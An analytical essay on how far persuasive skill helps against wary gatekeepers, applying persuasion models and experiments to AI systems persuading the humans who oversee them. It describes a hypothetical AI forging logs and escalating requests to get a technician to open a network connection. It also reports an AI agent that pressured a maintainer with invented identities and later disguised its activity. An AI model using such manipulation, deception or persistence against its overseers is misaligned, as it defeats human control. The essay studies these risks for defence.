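# Whether persuasive skill pays off against wary listeners, and what follows for AI

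## What persuasive skill, wariness and gatekeeping mean

Persuasion is influence aimed at changing what another person believes or does. Some people are far better at it than others, and conversational AI systems have also become good at it. Most research measures how far a persuader moves ordinary listeners, who have no particular reason to resist. Researchers know much less about listeners who have prepared to refuse, and even less about how much better a good persuader does with them than a mediocre one.

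Suppose a company runs an AI system on servers with no internet connection. A technician can open a connection, but her manager has told her never to do it for the system, whatever the reason. One night the system messages her that a backup is failing, that customer records will be gone by morning, that the manager isn't answering, and that the rule was surely meant for other situations. She refuses. The system sends a log file that supports its story, then asks for only ten minutes' access to one address, then says that her colleague on the day shift would have understood. How much more likely would she be to open the connection if the system were better at arguing?

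The technician is a gatekeeper, a person who can grant or refuse one specific request and knows that someone will try to persuade them to grant it. A human monitor has a broader job: watching an AI system and refusing, reporting or stopping what it does. A gatekeeper can refuse every time, but a monitor mostly can't, because a system is useless if all its actions are blocked. The monitor therefore has to judge case by case, and the system gets a new chance to argue each time.

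Something close to the technician's night has already happened. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent, during a test of hacking ability, had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the agent, once challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. A single refusal, by a maintainer who presumably had no warning that an AI agent was coming, doesn't show how often such attempts would work or how a more skilled agent would have done.

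The answer matters because people oversee AI systems, which now argue better than skilled humans, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found them more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and warn that a system with its own aims could sway the people who audit it. If extra skill makes little difference against a prepared monitor, human oversight stays mostly effective as the systems improve. If it makes a large difference, each new model weakens that oversight even when the monitor hasn't changed, and developers need safeguards that don't depend on one person's resolve. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) tracks harmful manipulation as a severe risk, but classifies it as misuse, in which people use a model to manipulate others on a large scale, and this differs from a system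 manipulating its own monitor.

### Persuasion, manipulation and skill

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats persuasion as the broad category and divides it by method. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it forcibly removes options. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) illustrates the difference between rational persuasion and manipulation with a medical example, in which one AI model gives someone facts that help them decide well about their health and another uses fear to push them into a decision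 that harms it.

In the technician's case, a genuine log file would be rational persuasion and a forged one would be deception. The remark about her colleague is harder to classify because philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the proposed definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Ordinary examples pose problems for all of them. Most people would call a teenager who nags for a new phone manipulative, even though the teenager hides nothing and tricks nobody. A definition based on pressure covers the nagging but leaves out pure misdirection.

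That dispute is central to ethics, but it matters less to a gatekeeper, because the door is equally open whether a sound argument or a guilt trip opened it. So persuasive skill has to cover both. It is whatever lets one persuader move the same listener further than another persuader would, given the same case to argue. That includes tact and a feel for the other person, as well as knowing more facts or typing faster. It doesn't include mere willingness to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success.

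Experiments probably test the milder tactics a persuader could use. Researchers can't ethically do participants real harm, and few would let a persuader threaten someone's job or spend a month trying to persuade them.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

The political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues follow the usual design. Each participant rated a policy stance on three questions scored from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a persuader or to a control group whose members chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. Afterwards everyone answered the questions again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final averages, adjusted for participants' initial ratings. The control chat is meant to account for any change that comes from answering the questions twice or from having a conversation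 of any kind.

Researchers state such effects in percentage points (pp), which can mean two things. On an attitude scale, a 10 pp effect means that the average answer moved ten points out of a hundred. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone signs a petition, it means that ten more people in every hundred did so. The second kind of outcome is compliance with a request, which is what a gatekeeper has to decide on. Many papers also divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, so that readers can compare studies with different scales. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations.

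The control group determines what a persuasion effect measures. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Their control group read information cards that already favoured one side, so the effects measure what a conversation adds to slanted reading. An effect of 5 percentage points over those cards is arguably more impressive than the same effect over a chat about nothing in particular.

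When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. That decay is a serious problem for a political campaign, but it hardly matters for the system trying to get an internet connection, since the technician only has to agree for ten minutes.

### Three claims about skill

People who doubt that a brilliant persuader could talk its way past a guard may be making any of three claims, which are often confused. The claims can be drawn on a graph with persuasive skill on the horizontal axis and the chance of success on the vertical axis. Returns to skill are the slope of the curve, meaning how much the chance of success grows as the persuader gets better.

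One claim is that persuasive skill has diminishing returns for everyone, so each further step in skill adds less persuasion than the step before it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) raises this possibility, citing theories that human persuadability has hard psychological limits, which may cap what better AI can achieve. This claim isn't specific to wary listeners, who could respond to increases in skill exactly as everyone else does.

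Another claim is that wariness lowers the return to skill, so the curve of agreement against skill is less steep for a wary listener than for a less wary one. If a wary listener agrees 20 percentage points less often at every level of skill, the better persuader still gains just as much from being better as with anyone else. Let *p*(*s*, *w*) be the chance that a listener with wariness *w* agrees when the persuader has skill *s*. Diminishing returns means ∂²*p*/∂*s*² < 0, the claim about wariness means ∂²*p*/∂*s*∂*w* < 0, and neither implies the other.

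The strongest claim is that some listeners cannot be moved however skilled the persuader, so their curve is flat at zero. This is very hard to establish. If a hundred gatekeepers all refuse, the true success rate could still be nearly 3 in 100 by the usual 95% standard. Even if the rate is truly zero at one level of skill, a more skilled persuader might succeed.

The figures below are invented. They give the chance of success, in percent, for a persuader at five levels of skill.

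| Skill level | Unprepared listener | Wary, gentler slope | Wary, late rise | Immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 52 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 58 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 5 | 45 | 0 |

Someone who tests persuaders only at levels 1 to 3 would need a very large sample to tell the last three columns apart, and would reasonably conclude that wariness had flattened the curve. At level 5 the columns differ widely. In the late-rise column, going from level 4 to level 5 adds 30 pp for the wary listener but only 2 pp for the unprepared listener, who had little room left to move. So "wariness lowers the return to skill" can be true over one range of skill and false over the next, and evidence from human persuaders, or from the AI systems of a given year, covers only part of the full range.

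A listener's wariness may also rise with the persuader's skill. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, reports a friend's view that people, unlike software, adapt to new exploits and push back. On the graph, the listener would keep dropping to a lower curve as skill increased, so success could level off even if every curve were steep. The essay replies that some historical figures did gain great power. That is a fair answer about nations, but it doesn't settle much about a guard with one instruction. The friend's argument doesn't either, because adapting takes time and someone has to notice the need to adapt.

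### Four kinds of wariness

"Wary" covers at least four conditions, and an experiment that creates one of them may tell us little about the others.

A listener may simply disagree with the speaker. Such listeners have counterarguments ready, but they usually have no stake in keeping their view and can change it without breaking a promise. Disagreement alone therefore seems to be weak protection against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, among participants who initially opposed the stance they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. These participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy, and they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

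Or someone may have warned the listener that the speaker is trying to persuade her. Even if she has no opinion on the matter, the warning changes how much she trusts what she hears and how hard she looks for anything misleading. Most persuasion experiments include no such warning or leave it unclear. In the experiments just mentioned, nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

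A third condition is a reward for being right, as when a buyer is spending her own money. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, describes an experiment of roughly this type, in which 1,242 people in the US answered quiz questions while a human or an AI steered them towards correct or false answers. Someone who wants to be right should accept a good argument, so the reward protects her only as far as she can tell a good argument from one that merely sounds good.

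The technician's condition is different again, because training or a rule binds her to refuse. She is supposed to say no even if she believes everything she is told about the backup, so a persuader has to argue about the rule rather than the merits of the request. It can argue that the rule doesn't cover this case, or that the manager would surely make an exception. How well the rule holds depends a good deal on whether she thinks she is allowed to make exceptions.

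Real gatekeepers often combine several of these. A guard with a rule to follow, for example, may also know that someone will try to persuade her to break it, and may lose her job if they succeed.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong? (2026)* tested whether knowing a subject makes people harder to mislead about it. In physics, logic and probability, it found no domain in which expertise predicted greater resistance. Need for cognition, a taste for effortful thinking, did predict resistance. The persuader succeeded about 4 percentage points less often with people one standard deviation higher on that trait. This is only a modest correlation, but the findings suggest that choosing monitors for their technical knowledge will not by itself ensure that they are wary.

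### Moving an opinion and obtaining an act

Opinions can change by degrees. A person who moves from 20 to 32 on a 100-point scale has shifted a lot by the standards of the field but is still opposed. An act such as opening the connection either happens or it doesn't. The technician might come to think the system's request is quite reasonable and still refuse it because of the rule. She might also give in while thinking it's a bad idea, because it is four in the morning and she wants the messages to stop.

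In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to UK adults about real petitions. They then measured, in the same people, how far support for the petition had shifted and who signed it with a name and email address. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, but the AIs that shifted opinions most were not the ones that obtained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, these results can't rule out a sizeable correlation, and the eight strategies differed little in the signatures they won. Still, the results make it harder to treat persuasive skill as a single ability, because a persuader who ranks at the top for changing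 opinions may rank near the middle for getting people to act.

The petition figures don't apply to gatekeepers either. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause but hadn't yet acted, whereas the shifts in opinion came mostly from people who didn't support it. A gatekeeper has orders to refuse and isn't a supporter who has yet to act. Signing also takes a minute, and no one had forbidden it.

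Averages also mislead when one success is enough. A political campaign that moves one voter in a hundred has achieved very little, but a system that needs only one yes, with a 1% chance per attempt, has about a 63% chance of getting it in a hundred independent attempts. Attempts on the same technician are not independent, because each one may make her more suspicious or more tired.

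## What theories of persuasion predict for a suspicious listener

Economists and psychologists have several models of persuasion that apply to a listener who distrusts the speaker. The models differ on how much persuasive skill helps, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the listener understands about the speaker. Under one set of assumptions, even a perfect persuader almost never convinces a sufficiently wary listener, while under another, the same listener can end up believing almost anything if the evidence is long and confusing.

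### A listener who knows how the persuader chooses

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) asks whether a persuader can gain anything from a listener who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires and knows the persuader wants to influence her. In their example, a prosecutor faces a judge who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and convicts if her belief reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but has to report all the results.

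Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts only the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor does better with a less accurate investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 defendants are guilty, so the judge believes each is 50% likely to be guilty, and she convicts them all. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but at 50% convicting is as good a decision for her as acquitting.

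No investigation could get more than 60 convictions, and the reason gives a general limit. A listener who knows how the persuader chooses what to reveal has already allowed for the slant, so her belief can rise on some occasions only if it falls on others. Averaged over everything she might hear, it has to equal the belief *p* she started with. Let *t* be the belief at which she acts, and *A* the chance that she acts. Her belief is at least *t* when she acts and at least zero when she doesn't, so

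*p* ≥ *A* × *t* + (1 − *A*) × 0, and therefore *A* ≤ *p*/*t*.

For the judge this limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Suppose the technician guarding the internet connection thinks there is a 1% chance that a real emergency justifies opening it, and would want to be 90% sure before she did. Her limit is 0.01/0.9, about 1.1%. A persuader that always proved the truth would get the connection opened 1% of the time, when the emergency was real. Perfect skill adds about 0.1 percentage points to that, compared with 30 for the prosecutor. The gain over plain proof is *p*(1 − *t*)/*t*, which approaches zero as *t* approaches 1. So in this model a high standard of proof lowers the return to skill.

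The 1.1% includes the nights with a real emergency. If she is right to be 90% sure whenever she acts, at most one in ten of her actions is a mistake, which means at most one mistake in every 891 nights without an emergency.

All of this depends on the listener knowing how the persuader chooses what to reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow ensure this by assuming that the persuader commits openly to an investigation and reports the result truthfully, roughly as drug companies do when they register a trial in advance. An AI system asking for a favour at night makes no such commitment. But they also show that a persuader never gains by losing the power to commit, so the limit also applies to a persuader that lies, as long as the listener correctly anticipates how it lies.

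The technician may well not know how often the system forges evidence. Suppose she believes that a real emergency always produces a certain kind of log file, and that on a night without one the system would forge such a file only one time in a thousand. When she sees the file, the probability she assigns to an emergency rises from 1% to about 91%, and she opens the connection. If the system in fact forges the file every night, it succeeds every night. She reasoned correctly and set a high standard of proof, but her mistake about how often the system forges files was enough to raise its success rate from about 1% to 100%.

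Kamenica and Gentzkow also exclude bribes, threats and anything else that changes what the listener stands to gain or lose, which would presumably include guilt and exhaustion. If the technician's rule binds her whatever she believes about the backup, the limit applies instead to whether the rule covers this case. She has a starting belief and a standard of proof on that question too.

In the theory, the persuader always finds the best possible message, so skill never varies. Real persuaders have to search for it, and *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computation this takes as a main difficulty in persuasion. On that view, a more skilled persuader gets closer to the best possible message. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tried something like this with AI on both sides, using a small language model as the listener. Stronger models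 such as DeepSeek-R1 moved the listener considerably further, and training by trial and error brought a very small persuader up to the level of much larger ones. But the listener stayed fixed while the persuader trained against it, so the results may partly reflect a persuader exploiting a listener that couldn't learn its habits, like the technician who misjudges how often the system forges logs.

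### When the listener can check the facts

Suspicion protects a listener much more reliably when the persuader can hide facts but can't misstate them. Milgrom analysed such a salesperson in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and credits Grossman with essentially the same argument, published in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). If the buyer assumes the worst about every missing fact, any seller whose figures are better than the worst gains by showing them, so sellers end up disclosing everything. The buyer's suspicion is also correct, because only a seller with the worst figures has no reason to disclose them.

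If a real backup failure always produces an error code that the technician can look up on another machine, she can conclude that a system reporting a failure without giving the code is wrong. Persuasive skill makes no difference in this case, because every system has to show the code and she bases her decision on it.

The argument works only if the listener can tell that something is missing. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and finds that the seller shows the most favourable ones. That buyer can still discount sensibly by assuming that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact shown. Milgrom leaves aside the harder case, in which the buyer doesn't know how many facts the seller has. The technician is closer to that position, because a system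 with access to millions of log entries can usually find a dozen alarming ones, and she doesn't know how many it looked through.

People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple version of the game in a laboratory. Senders revealed good news and held back bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A gatekeeper who faces only one serious attempt in a career gets no such feedback.

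### A persuader who supplies the interpretation

Often both sides can see the evidence, and the persuader offers an explanation of it. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) presents a theory of such cases. The listener has her own explanation of the evidence, hears the persuader's, and adopts whichever makes the evidence more probable. She doesn't ask why the persuader is offering that explanation or how many others the persuader tried first.

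In their example, an investor named Pat thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good, and he will invest in one if he is at least 50% sure that it is good. He is considering a fund that did well last year. He believes that a good fund does well 75% of the time and a bad one 25% of the time, so the overall chance of a good year is 35%. Having seen one, he is 43% sure that the fund is good, which is too low for him to invest. A broker then gives him no new facts about the fund, but tells him that good funds always have good years and that bad ones have them slightly less than a fifth of the time. This explanation makes last year's result just as probable as Pat's did, so he accepts it. He is now 57% sure that the fund is good, and he invests.

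There is also a limit to how far a persuader's story can raise the listener's belief. By the rules of probability, her new belief is her starting belief *p*, times the probability of the evidence if the persuader's conclusion is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Under the persuader's story, the first of those probabilities can be at most 1. The second must be at least *f*, the probability of the evidence under her own explanation, or she would keep that explanation. Her new belief can therefore be at most *p*/*f*. For Pat, that is 0.2/0.35, or 57%. If he had started out thinking that only 10% of funds were good, no story could have persuaded him.

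The technician starts at 1% and acts at 90%, so a story can persuade her only if the evidence had a probability of about 1.1% or less under her own explanation. In Bayesian persuasion, the same number capped how often the persuader succeeds, whereas here it sets how surprising the evidence must be. Once the evidence is that surprising, the right story works every time.

Surprising evidence is common, because the exact contents of any detailed record are improbable. Suppose a log has nine ambiguous entries, and a gatekeeper's own explanation made each of them 60% likely, independently of the others. Together they had a probability of about 1%, and a persuader with the right story could make her 99% confident in their claim. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove more generally that with enough ambiguous data, a persuader can produce any belief that the clear data hasn't already ruled out, and that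 more clear data limits the persuader. A long log that nobody can quite interpret is therefore worse for a gatekeeper than no log.

That result assumes a listener who will consider any story, an assumption Schwartzstein and Sunderam themselves call unrealistic. In another of their examples, an investor looks at an entrepreneur who failed twice and then succeeded three times, and puts the chance of another success at 57%. A persuader can raise that to 80% if the only story the investor will consider is that something changed at some point and the early failures no longer count, and to 99% if he will consider any story. We don't know how far real gatekeepers are from that extreme, though a technician who knows the backup software well would probably reject many stories immediately.

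A wary listener could hold a story from an interested party to a higher standard. If the technician insisted that the system's story fit the evidence ten times better than her own, her highest possible belief would fall tenfold. The persuader would then need fourteen ambiguous entries instead of nine. This gives her some protection, but a persuader with plenty of material could still persuade her. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also warn that this kind of scepticism makes people respond less to all evidence, including evidence that should persuade them.

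In this theory, having a good explanation ready protects her better. If her manager has told her that the system will produce alarming logs whenever it is trying to get a connection, an alarming log is no surprise, *f* is close to 1, and no story can raise her belief much above 1%. Forewarning would work here by giving her an explanation for the log, rather than by making her generally distrustful. But she will also ignore the log on the night when the backup really is failing.

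In this theory, skill is the ability to think of a story that fits the evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners can judge stories but can't invent them. A persuader also does better if it can tell each listener a different story in private, which a chatbot does by default. Rivals make persuasion harder, because the story that fits best usually makes the evidence unremarkable and so hardly changes anyone's mind. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's courtroom example, prosecution and defence cancel each other out, and the jury decides as it would have done without the disputed evidence. But when the two sides speak in turn, a prosecutor who goes first can sometimes convince the jury so thoroughly that no reply helps. So a colleague with a dull explanation for the log would have to be there when the system makes its case.

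### When wariness only delays success

*Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) starts from a court that takes evidence at face value, without considering who produced it or why. In the simplest version of the model, the court multiplies its starting odds of guilt (the chance of guilt divided by the chance of innocence) by the strength of the prosecution's evidence relative to the defence's. A court that starts at 1% and convicts at 90% has to go from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 9 to 1, so it convicts if and only if the prosecution's evidence is at least 891 times as strong as the defence's. The same number appeared earlier, where a listener who knows the persuader's habits makes one mistake for every 891 nights without an emergency. A listener who takes evidence at face value has no such protection once the persuader can produce evidence that strong.

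Persuaders rarely know exactly what a listener believes beforehand, and that uncertainty turns the sudden jump into a smooth curve. If the two sides in court regard every starting belief as equally likely, the prosecution's chance of success *A* satisfies

ln[*A*/(1 − *A*)] = *s* − *w*,

where *s* is the logarithm of the relative strength of the evidence and *w* is ln[*t*/(1 − *t*)], which rises with the standard of proof. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. Statisticians call this a logistic model, and it puts the contest in simple terms: skill adds to the log-odds and wariness subtracts from them. With equally strong evidence on both sides and a standard of proof of 99%, the chance of success is 1%.

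From that 1% baseline, each one-unit step in skill multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The chance of success rises to about 2.7%, then 7%, then 17%, so at first each step adds more than the last. In this model, greater wariness moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. Reaching any given chance of success therefore takes more skill, but further skill raises the chance from there as fast as it would with a less wary listener.

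Wariness might instead make a listener less sensitive to evidence of any kind. Skaperdas and Vaidya's exponent on the evidence ratio can represent this, though they don't discuss it as a form of wariness. If the exponent is a fifth of its usual size, each step in skill counts for a fifth as much. The table gives the persuader's chance of success, in percent, with an unprepared listener who starts at 50% and with the two kinds of wary listener.

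| Steps in skill | Unprepared | Wary, curve shifted | Wary, less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 73 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 95 | 17 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 98 | 36 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 99 | 60 | 2.7 |

The two wary listeners start out identical, but two steps up, testing about two hundred gatekeepers of each kind would probably be enough to tell them apart.

The rising returns in the shifted column depend on how one counts steps. If each step adds a fixed amount of evidence instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor, the same listener goes from 1% to 2.0%, 2.9% and 3.9%, and returns diminish slightly from the start. Nobody has a natural unit of persuasive skill, so the claim that skill has diminishing returns doesn't mean much without a specified scale.

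The claim that wariness lowers the return to skill is more robust, because it compares the same two persuaders with two different listeners, so the choice of unit doesn't affect it. In the shifted column, the claim is true for the first step but false for the fourth. Going from no steps to one adds 23 percentage points with the unprepared listener and under 2 with the wary one. Going from three to four adds 3 points with the unprepared listener and 19 with the wary one.

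### What psychologists add

The economic models treat skill as one quantity, but Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, from the 1980s, divides it in two. People who have the motivation and ability to think hard about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments. People who lack either rely on cues such as the speaker's confidence or credentials, or the number of arguments. In a well-known experiment, students heard arguments for a compulsory new exam. Those who thought it would affect them personally were swayed mainly by the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it was many years off were swayed mainly by the speaker's expertise.

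If wariness makes the technician scrutinise what she reads, charm should persuade her less and good arguments should persuade her more. This matters for AI because language models are good at producing arguments that stand up to a quick inspection. A closer inspection takes energy that she may not have at four in the morning. She may also scrutinise one-sidedly, looking for reasons to refuse instead of weighing the case. Petty and Cacioppo allow for this, and it would make good arguments less persuasive along with bad ones.

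The persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, describes what happens when a listener recognises a tactic. People learn over a lifetime how salespeople and advertisers operate. Someone who sees a friendly remark as a sales technique no longer takes it as friendly, and may trust the speaker less than if the speaker had said nothing. There is experimental evidence that listeners discount a persuader they have caught misleading them. When the system lowers its request from an open connection to ten minutes' access, it is using a standard bargaining move, and a technician who knows the move would probably become more suspicious.

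On this account, the chance of success may not rise steadily with skill. A mediocre persuader that uses familiar techniques clumsily could do worse than one that simply asks, while a very good persuader uses techniques the listener doesn't notice. Anyone who tested only clumsy persuaders would conclude that technique was useless against wary people. This account might also help explain why Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link between how often a model used manipulative tactics and how often it succeeded, though many other explanations are possible.

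A message also has to reach someone before it can persuade them. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller modeled the chance that a message changes someone's mind as the chance that they receive it times the chance that they then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but are better at rejecting those they disagree with, so people who pay moderate attention can be the easiest to persuade. Suppose, as an invented example, that inattentive people receive 20% of messages and accept half of those, moderately attentive people receive 60% and accept 30%, and very attentive people receive 95% and accept 5%. A message would then persuade 10%, 18% and about 5% of these groups, respectively.

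Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue that nearly all studies of political persuasion by AI measure only acceptance, because participants have agreed to sit through the conversation. The studies therefore leave out exposure, which is most of the difficulty for a political campaign because voters can ignore a chatbot. This omission matters much less for a gatekeeper such as a human monitor, whose job is to read what the system writes. Her exposure is close to 100%, which favours the persuader, and persuasion then depends entirely on acceptance. A rule that let her stop reading after one refusal would give her some of the protection voters have.

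### Repeated attempts

A system that fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the listener refuses all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, and the persuader succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* at 1%, this gives the 63% chance over a hundred attempts mentioned earlier, and the persuader reaches an even chance at the 69th. With *q* at 2.7%, one step up the logistic curve, the chance over a hundred attempts is about 93%, and the persuader reaches an even chance at the 26th. Small gains in skill, hard to detect in a single conversation, can therefore matter a great deal over many. A mediocre persuader that can try a hundred times also does better than one with a 17% chance on its only attempt, so persistence substitutes for skill. A second approver would help by lowering *q*.

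Attempts on one person are seldom independent. The listener in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model would treat a hundred messages about one supposed emergency as a single long message, and the chance that her belief *ever* reaches *t* would still be at most *p*/*t*, or 1.1%. If the persuader instead invents a hundred separate emergencies, each with an independent 1 in 891 chance of success, at least one succeeds about 11% of the time. Persistence also achieves less if the listener grows more suspicious with every refusal. If *q* starts at 1% and falls by a tenth after each attempt, the persuader's total chance of success never reaches 10%. Fatigue has the opposite effect, but none of these models covers it.

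An average of 1% can also hide large differences between people. It could mean that every technician gives way one time in a hundred, or that one technician in a hundred always gives way and the rest never do. In the second case, a hundred attempts on the same technician have only a 1% chance of any success, but one attempt on each of a hundred technicians has a 63% chance of reaching at least one who gives way.

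## Experiments that compare weak and strong persuaders

The theories don't specify how steeply persuasion rises with skill. Researchers can measure part of this relationship by having weak and strong persuaders argue the same case to randomly assigned listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues did this on a large scale in the experiments that compared AI systems with human experts. Their human persuaders ranged from unprepared crowd workers to debating champions.

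### From crowd workers to world champions

The listeners came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned about £12 an hour. Each conversation was about one of ten UK policy stances. It usually lasted six exchanges over 14 minutes, and the listener could leave after two exchanges.

The weakest persuaders were 132 Prolific workers who had no preparation. To find better amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 workers competed over three weeks, and invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They got three weeks' notice and voted on which stances to argue, and the other persuaders argued the same stances. The professionals were 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about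 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Later, 43 of the debaters were coached and tried again.

The best tenth of the random workers earned a £10 bonus. In every other group, the top four won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament's best amateurs and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, typically £8 to £10, which was larger when their effect was larger relative to the AI's.

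| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice | 6.9 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours' research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | As above, plus 8 hours' coaching | 9.7 |
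| AI systems | – | – | An instruction to argue with information | 13.9 |

The AI figure comes from the first two studies. In an analysis that also included the canvassers' study, the AI's effect was about a point lower. It was 4.6 points higher than the debaters' effect and 8.2 points higher than the random laypeople's.

### What skill gained the humans

Only 5 percentage points separate an unprepared crowd worker from a coached debating champion, and the groups in between are hard to tell apart. For example, the 95% interval is 5.8 to 8.7 points for the selected laypeople and 6.8 to 9.7 for the debaters. The canvassers, who had held thousands of conversations, did about as well as amateurs who had held thirteen, though much of the canvassers' experience was presumably in speech rather than text.

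The better groups also had better pay or more time to prepare, so the differences between groups don't measure skill alone. The researchers estimated that the standard deviation among persuaders within a group was about 0.7 points. If the tournament's entrants varied that much and followed a normal distribution, picking the top tenth without error would have raised the average by about 1.2 points. The selected laypeople did 2.5 points better than the random ones. By this rough calculation, practice and money may account for half the gain or more, unless the entrants varied by more than 0.7 points.

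The estimate of 0.7 is imprecise. Each debater held about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's ability precisely, and the statistical model detected no differences between individual debaters. Still, no individual stood out, and the highest estimate for any of the 275 people, 9.9 points for a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI's. The method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, but the researchers reached the same conclusion without that adjustment. So it makes little difference which trained persuader talks to listeners like these.

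Eight hours of coaching raised the debaters' effect by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Coaching may have had no effect, or it may have helped as much as the difference between random and selected laypeople. The coaching was also short, so the result may not apply to longer training.

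The AI moved similar listeners several points further than the humans did on the same issues, so the humans' listeners were not close to their limit. Testing only the humans could easily have suggested that they were, since years of competitive debating gained so little. The humans were held back mostly by their own limitations or by the conditions they worked under.

### Volume and speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI with added delays of about 92 seconds and instructions to keep its messages to about the debaters' length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted one.

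The slowed AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the thirteen groups of humans and versions of the AI in the first two studies, the logarithm of this number, the claim density, accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. If *c* is the number of claims, the relation is roughly

effect = *a* + *b* ln *c*,

so one more claim adds about *b*/*c*, which shrinks as the claims pile up. The reported averages give a rough idea of the size of *b*. The debaters made about 3 claims per conversation before coaching, and the unrestricted AI made 37 and did 6.0 points better, which puts *b* at about 2.4. A fourth claim would then add 0.7 points and a thirty-eighth about 0.06.

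Each doubling of the number of claims adds about 1.7 points, however many came before, so the return per claim diminishes sharply. But an AI can produce more claims very easily, so the number of claims isn't a good measure of its effort, and the limit is the listener's time. The AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Two more doublings at the same density would take over half an hour. Few volunteers would read for that long, but a human monitor might have to.

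Volume doesn't explain everything, even in this experiment. After coaching, the debaters made between 4 and 5 claims per conversation, and the slowed AI needed about 12 claims and more exchanges to match them, so each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive. At the same number of claims, the humans scored 1.4 points higher than all the AI versions taken together, though the interval just included zero. The chat software may also have limited the humans, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

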